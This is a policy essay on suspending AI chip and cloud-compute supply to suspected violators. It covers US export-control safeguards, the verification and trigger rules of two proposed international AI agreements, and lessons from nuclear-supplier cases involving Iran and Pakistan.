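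That reviewer also needs to decide quickly and have the power to end the measure. The appeal against a temporary denial order, which takes about three weeks, is a reasonable model. For the Entity List, Congress would probably have to change the Export Control Reform Act, because the courts have read it as excluding ordinary review. The change could limit judges to the question asked in the Xiaomi case, which was whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and leave foreign policy to the government. The judge in that case started by deferring to the government and still found its evidence insufficient, so this kind of review need not involve the second-guessing that officials may fear.

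Entity List entries should also expire unless officials renew them. If the Jinhua listing had lasted 180 days at a time, as temporary denial orders do, BIS would have had to renew it ten times before the acquittal. Some renewals would be routine. A guilty company could also try to wait out the deadline, so the government should be able to renew a listing as often as the facts about that company justify. The suspension of the Affiliates Rule also has an expiry date, but that date is tied to the trade truce, not to whether subsidiaries are diverting goods.

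Existing law neglects compensation more than any other safeguard. Xiaomi could recover nothing, and the US did not agree to pay for the Yinhe's lost month. Xiaomi's market value fell by $10 billion in about a month, and a government that had to cover every loss of that kind might never dare to act. Paying only for lost computing would cost far less. A mistaken one-week suspension of 20,000 H100s, at $2 per chip per hour, would cost $6.7 million in rent, and the provider could make up much of the delay by giving the customer extra chips afterwards. Innocent customers of the same data center should also be compensated. A company that lied about its owners or refused to answer reasonable questions should not be, because it caused much of its own loss.

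Suppliers also need legal protection, or they may wait for an order that comes too late. A law like the one that protects banks when they report suspicious customers could protect a chip seller or cloud provider that holds a shipment or suspends an account for a few days. To qualify, the supplier would have to record its evidence, report the case and restore service when the suspicion is resolved. The law should not protect suppliers that terminate service permanently or use a weak suspicion as an excuse to interrupt a competitor's training run.

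The same law should cover suppliers that keep serving a suspect because investigators want to watch it. A provider that has reported its suspicions can no longer claim ignorance, and BIS could use the report against the provider if the customer turns out to be guilty. Officials who want an account kept open should ask in writing, set an end date, and promise not to penalise the provider for serving the customer until then.

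## Cut-offs under an international agreement on AI

Existing export law depends mostly on who receives computing power, which is why the main question in the Megaspeed case was who really owned the company. If states agreed to limit the size of training runs, the developer's identity would matter much less, and a reliable FLOP count could be enough to establish a violation. China would also have to police its own chip makers, which are largely beyond the reach of a Western cut-off. But governments that distrust each other would have to decide whether one of them had cheated.

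Two detailed proposals, neither of them government policy, show how this might work.

### The draft agreement of November 2025

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote a full treaty text with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants states to halt progress towards superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) until developers can build it safely.

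The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Anyone with a cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, must keep it in a declared and monitored facility. Sixteen H100s have a combined TPP of about 253,000, which is 1/47 of BIS's November 2026 threshold for rented computing power.

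These low limits make a breach easier to prove. If inspectors found 24 networked H100s in an undeclared building, they would not need to show what the chips were computing or who was using them. The draft also presumes that unauthorised development above the limits is aimed at superintelligence, so an accuser would not have to prove the model's purpose. But a university laboratory with three ordinary servers could be in breach through carelessness.

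Under Article VI, members refuse by default to sell AI chips or chip-making equipment to states outside the agreement. Chip sales between members are allowed by default, though a technical body tracks them. Sales of chip-making equipment need approval even between members, because a state could build up a chip industry and then leave the agreement.

Outsiders could still rent chips located in member states. Scher and colleagues reason that monitors would already be checking those chips for prohibited training, but say members could ban such rentals if necessary. Allowing rentals is more lenient than the November 2026 US rule. It makes sense if the monitoring works, because an operator can stop a rented chip at any time and an outsider that can rent has less reason to build its own supply.

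Under Article VII, an operator must power off its hardware if the technical body cannot get enough assurance that the hardware is free of prohibited uses, even without any evidence of wrongdoing. This puts the burden of proof on the operator, much as BIS's presumption puts it on a data center that won't identify its customers. If the monitoring tools were poor, many honest operators would have to switch off their machines.

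### Who judges a suspected breach

A member that suspects another must notify it. The accused state then has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the accuser can take the case to an Executive Council, which initially consists of the United States and China. The council can order a challenge inspection (a visit at short notice to a suspected site), and the host must grant access within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials can watch the site and search departing vehicles.

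The deadlines for these steps add up to about six days, not counting the council's deliberations, which the draft doesn't limit. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take 29 days on 1,000 H100s. If the accused state used all the time allowed, a covert developer could complete about a fifth of that run in those six days.

A bigger problem is that the council decides by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own sites. The accused state must also approve the inspectors. Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but a challenge inspection under that treaty goes ahead unless three quarters of its council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Even so, no state requested one in the convention's first 25 years, which suggests that governments are also reluctant to accuse each other formally.

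If the council finds a breach, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". These include sabotage by hacking, seizure of chips and military strikes on data centers.

Article XII lets a state take such action without waiting for a finding if it has "credible evidence" that someone is violating the limits or is about to, and if the action is necessary and proportionate. Except in emergencies, the state must first try other measures, such as trade or asset restrictions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

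China could veto an inspection even if another state had good evidence against it, yet that state would still have permission to attack the suspected site. The draft allows members to restrict trade while they investigate but does not require them to. The technical body could hold back new chips, since it must approve every transfer and receives 14 days' notice. But each council member can veto the body's decisions, so this power would also be weakest against the two states with the most computing power.

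A state that expects to lose its case might prefer to leave the agreement. It would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions, so a promise to disarm when leaving may be worth little.

### Plan A and the chance that a covert project wins

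In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year scenario of what the group thinks governments should do. In the scenario, the United States and China strike a deal in the late 2020s and delay superintelligence until 2040.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the scenario, says the two governments tell chip makers to deliver only to licensed customers, so a buyer without a license gets no chips even if no one suspects it. The governments also move existing chips into data centers that the other side can audit. The AI Futures Project expects to trace 98.5% of existing chips. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, put the share of AI computing power in large data centers that states could declare at about 99%. They report that the monitoring hardware might add 0.1%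 to 1% to the cost of each new data center.

To win, a covert project must stay undetected and progress fast enough to matter. In the plan's best-known estimate, quoted on the AI Futures Project's blog, the chance of both is "less than 10%" in the plan's scenario. The authors conclude that China would not find such a project worth attempting.

The estimate assumes, as the scenario does, that the US government carries out the plan competently. It also assumes, among other things, that few chips are diverted. According to a supplement quoted in *Additional research for Plan A*, a Chinese effort that began a year before the deal could divert between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. In the scenario, the covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with some 200 million worldwide.

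At 40% efficiency, 500,000 H100s could still complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in six days, so the paper doesn't claim that a covert project would struggle to train a large model. It predicts that the project would lose a long race against open projects with hundreds of times more computing power, and calculates that it would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

The estimate is low in large part because secrecy would have to last a decade. The table shows the chance of staying hidden for two lengths of time, using invented yearly chances of discovery.

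| Chance of discovery each year | Still hidden after 3 years | Still hidden after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 35% |
| 20% | 51% | 11% |
| 30% | 34% | 3% |

If a better training method let the project finish in three years, its chances would improve greatly even if the inspectors were just as good. Participants in the AI Futures Project's online discussion objected that researchers might discover such a method, efficient enough to run on modest hardware. Defenders of the plan replied that most such advances depend on a lot of computing power, and that the plan deliberately slows research on algorithms. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges that its team had differing intuitions about covert projects and remains substantially uncertain.

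The supplement's figure is also for chips that China could divert without giving the US "unambiguous evidence of violation". US officials might still have ambiguous evidence, such as an unexplained shipment or a worried engineer's report, and would have to decide whether this evidence justified a cut-off.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog made a different objection: China would gain from a deal that slowed America even if its covert project never won. Whether a 10% chance deters a government depends on what failure costs. If p is the chance of winning, G the gain from winning and C the cost of failing, cheating pays when:

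p × G > (1 − p) × C

If a covert project has a 10% chance of winning, it is worth attempting only if the gain from winning is more than nine times the loss from failing (C). If failing brings no loss, any chance of winning is enough. A credible threat of a cut-off is one way to raise C, so the estimate of what China would choose depends partly on how the other side would respond if it discovered the project.

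Plan A is vague on this point. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) criticises it for having no procedure to settle disputes short of each side destroying the other's computing power. In one episode, the American and Chinese leaders disagree about a new training technique and settle the matter with bargaining and threats. The critic doubts that either government would put so much of its economy at its rival's mercy without knowing the rules. A dangerous advance in AI might be visible only to experts who disagree about it, unlike a missile launch, which radar can detect.

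A defender of the plan replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better one, and that transparency with improvised bargaining would still be better than no deal. That may be true, but suspending chip deliveries is an obvious step between an angry phone call and the destruction of a data center, and both governments could agree on its terms in advance.

### Stopping new supply and finding hidden chips

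Both proposals include measures to control future chips and to find existing ones. Koopmanschap and Barten consider controlling future chips much easier. For each measure, they ask at what cluster size it stops working, which they call its "enforcement breaking point".

They find no such size for controls on new chips. Inspectors can follow each chip from the factory to a monitored data center, whether the buyer orders 100 or 100,000. So few companies make the chips, the memory and the manufacturing equipment that governments could halt production altogether if tracking failed. A small batch would be easier to steal in transit than a large one, and secret factories might become feasible if simpler chips were enough. But a secret factory would still be larger and easier to find than the clusters it supplied.

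Below a certain size, a hidden cluster is hard to find because its building looks ordinary from outside. The 1,000 H100s that could exceed the draft agreement's limit in a month are a tenth of the smallest cluster that satellites can reliably detect. Better training methods will make the problem harder. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would need less than 10^22 in a little over four years, below the level at which their draft requires any approval.

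Supply controls also shrink a hidden stockpile over time by making it harder to replace chips that fail. A participant in the Plan A discussion thought most chips break after about five years of use. If so, a project that needed a decade would have to replace its chips at least once or start with enough spares. A supply cut-off could therefore seriously damage a slow project even if inspectors never found it, but it would not affect a run that finished in a month.

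Koopmanschap and Barten assess only technical feasibility. They leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which may be the main obstacles to stopping supply. The governments of Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, China and the United States would have to restrain their own companies, and some of those companies' customers would be allies.

### What nuclear suppliers do during an investigation

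Governments that export nuclear equipment have faced this problem for half a century. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members, formed after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The group decides by consensus, and its guidelines are politically but not legally binding.

If a member believes that a buyer has broken its undertakings, the guidelines call on members to consult promptly to determine whether the violation is real and how serious it is. During the consultations, no member should do anything that could undermine measures the others may adopt, and each should consider suspending its transfers of specialised nuclear items. The members should then agree on a response, which can include ending nuclear trade with the buyer.

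The guidelines add steps for cases before the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects nuclear sites. If the agency reports a serious breach, suppliers should consider suspending transfers while it investigates. If its Board of Governors then finds non-compliance, the group holds a special meeting within a month. Each government or the UN Security Council still makes the final decision.

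The IAEA's own power to suspend assistance comes later in the process. Under Article XII of its statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the board. If the board agrees, it calls on the state to correct the problem and informs the Security Council. The board can suspend assistance and demand the return of materials and equipment only if the state fails to correct the problem within a reasonable time.

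The guidelines are more useful for a suspected covert developer, because their call for restraint applies before anything has been proved. A version for chips could call on every supplier state to hold new shipments to the suspect while members compare evidence, and to refuse orders that another member had put on hold. That would have helped with Megaspeed, which kept receiving deliveries after Nvidia's private ban. The guidelines' weakness is the word "consider", which lets any member keep selling.

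### Iran, 2002 to 2006

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. IAEA officials visited Natanz in February 2003 and saw a uranium enrichment plant under construction. By November the agency had reported that Iran had concealed nuclear work for 18 years.

The board deplored this but did not formally find non-compliance. Britain, France and Germany were negotiating with Iran, which had agreed to suspend enrichment, and a finding would have required the board to involve the Security Council. The board made the finding on September 24, 2005, after Iran had restarted part of its programme. Twenty-two members voted in favour, Venezuela voted against and 12 abstained. The Security Council did not ban sensitive nuclear exports to Iran until December 2006, more than four years after the sites became public.

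The evidence was strong long before the finding, so the delay was mostly political. The delay had some benefit, because Iran suspended much of its enrichment work during the talks and had not yet produced enriched uranium in quantity. A similar delay would be more harmful with AI training, because a covert developer with 20,000 H100s could have completed seven successive runs of 10^26 FLOP between the exposure and the finding.

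Supplier states used the time differently. Russia kept building Iran's power reactor at Bushehr and in February 2005 signed a deal to supply its fuel. It could argue that the reactor was under inspection and that the fuel would return to Russia after use. A cloud provider might similarly argue that it should keep serving a suspect's monitored account while other suppliers withheld new chips.

### Pakistan and the missing certificate

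The United States tried a more automatic method with Pakistan. Under the Pressler Amendment of 1985, American aid and military sales could continue only if the President certified each year that Pakistan did not possess a nuclear explosive device. If he did not, the aid stopped without a vote or a formal accusation.

Presidents Reagan and Bush signed the certificates through 1989, despite growing evidence of a Pakistani weapons programme. Pakistan was the main route for American support to Afghan fighters against the Soviet army, which left Afghanistan in February 1989. In October 1990 Bush did not certify, and the aid ended. The Soviet withdrawal may not fully explain the change, because the intelligence had also become more alarming by then. Either way, the cut-off was automatic only after an official agreed to state what the government knew.

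The cut-off was also blunt, blocking the delivery of 28 F-16 fighters that Pakistan was paying for. The two countries did not settle the dispute over the money until 1998. Pakistan kept its nuclear programme and tested weapons in May 1998. The United States had waited to use its strongest pressure until Pakistan had, or nearly had, a bomb, when there was little left to prevent.

### Automatic, voted and unilateral triggers

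An AI agreement could start a cut-off in three ways.

| Trigger | Who gains | How someone could abuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic suspension on a defined event | States without a veto, and suppliers that need a clear rule | A cheat stays just outside the definition, or an official refuses to record the event |
| Suspension by vote | Members of the deciding body and their allies | A suspect's friends delay or block the vote |
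| Each supplier state decides alone | States that control a scarce part of the supply chain | A government punishes a commercial rival, or sells what another has refused |

Automatic suspension works best when everyone can see the event that triggers it. President Clinton imposed sanctions on India under another American law, the Glenn Amendment, in May 1998, two days after India's first nuclear test that month. Nobody disputed that the tests had happened. But by mid-July Congress had exempted financing for farm exports, so even automatic sanctions were soon weakened to protect a domestic industry.

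For AI, the event that triggers a cut-off should be something inspectors can record without interpretation, such as a refusal to open a site within 24 hours or a failure to produce chips listed in a register. A statistical estimate would be a dangerous trigger, because an accounting error like the one Epoch AI corrected in April 2026 could cause an innocent state to be cut off. But an accuser might request access to a secret military site to provoke a refusal. The draft agreement's limit of 20 challenge inspections per country each year would reduce that problem but not remove it.

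A vote allows members to weigh the evidence and hear the suspect, which protects an innocent state from a faulty alarm but gives a guilty one more time. The size of the body also affects the outcome. Iran had one supporter on the IAEA's 35-member board and lost the vote, but under the draft agreement's consensus rule, an objection from either Washington or Beijing would block action.

An agreement can stop a veto from blocking a cut-off by making the cut-off take effect unless members vote against it. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a complaint by one participant would restore UN sanctions after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September, although Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. The method favours the accuser, because the penalty takes effect if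 members cannot agree, so it suits a short hold on chips better than a permanent ban.

A supplier state acting alone can move fastest and use intelligence it would not show to a committee. The Netherlands could stop exports of lithography machines, and the United States could order an American cloud company to close an account. But other states may suspect commercial motives, especially after the United States blocked Nvidia's H20 chip in April 2025 and promised licenses three months later. A unilateral cut-off also fails if another state sells a substitute, as China could with Huawei's chips.

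The best design would probably make more harmful cut-offs harder to trigger. A recorded event, such as a refused inspection, could automatically halt deliveries of new chips for 30 days, since a mistaken halt does limited damage. Members could then vote to end the halt early, and no single state could veto the decision. Longer suspensions, and orders to power down a data center, would need a majority vote of the members other than the suspect. Supplier states could still act alone in an emergency if they gave the other members their reasons within days. The United States and China may refuse to give up their vetoes, in which case the agreement would restrain smaller states much more reliably than either of them.

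### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Time is the most obvious difference. Building an enrichment plant takes years, so nuclear suppliers can spend months consulting and still prevent most of the harm. A large cluster can finish a prohibited run while those consultations are still under way.

Nuclear material also leaves physical evidence. Inspectors at Natanz found particles of enriched uranium in dust samples, and they can weigh and seal the material a state declares. An AI developer, by contrast, can delete its logs and move its chips. The IAEA can ask for equipment back, but nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of an AI model.

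In other respects, AI suppliers are better placed than nuclear suppliers to enforce a cut-off. A cloud provider can close an account within the hour, whereas an exporter cannot switch off a reactor it has sold. The supply of advanced chips is also more concentrated than nuclear supply, so a joint refusal by a few governments would be harder to get around.

But cutting off chips would harm far more innocent people than cutting off nuclear imports. A country can usually buy other fuel for its power stations, but without AI chips it could fall behind in medicine, software and much of its industry. Its government would have good reason to call the cut-off an economic attack, even if the suspicion behind it was sincere.

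In the nuclear system, the governments that judge suspected breaches have also mostly not been suspects themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five states keep their weapons, and the main suspects since then have been countries without that status. Under an AI agreement, a large covert training run would be most likely in the United States or China, which have the most chips and engineers, and those two governments would also decide whether a breach had taken place.
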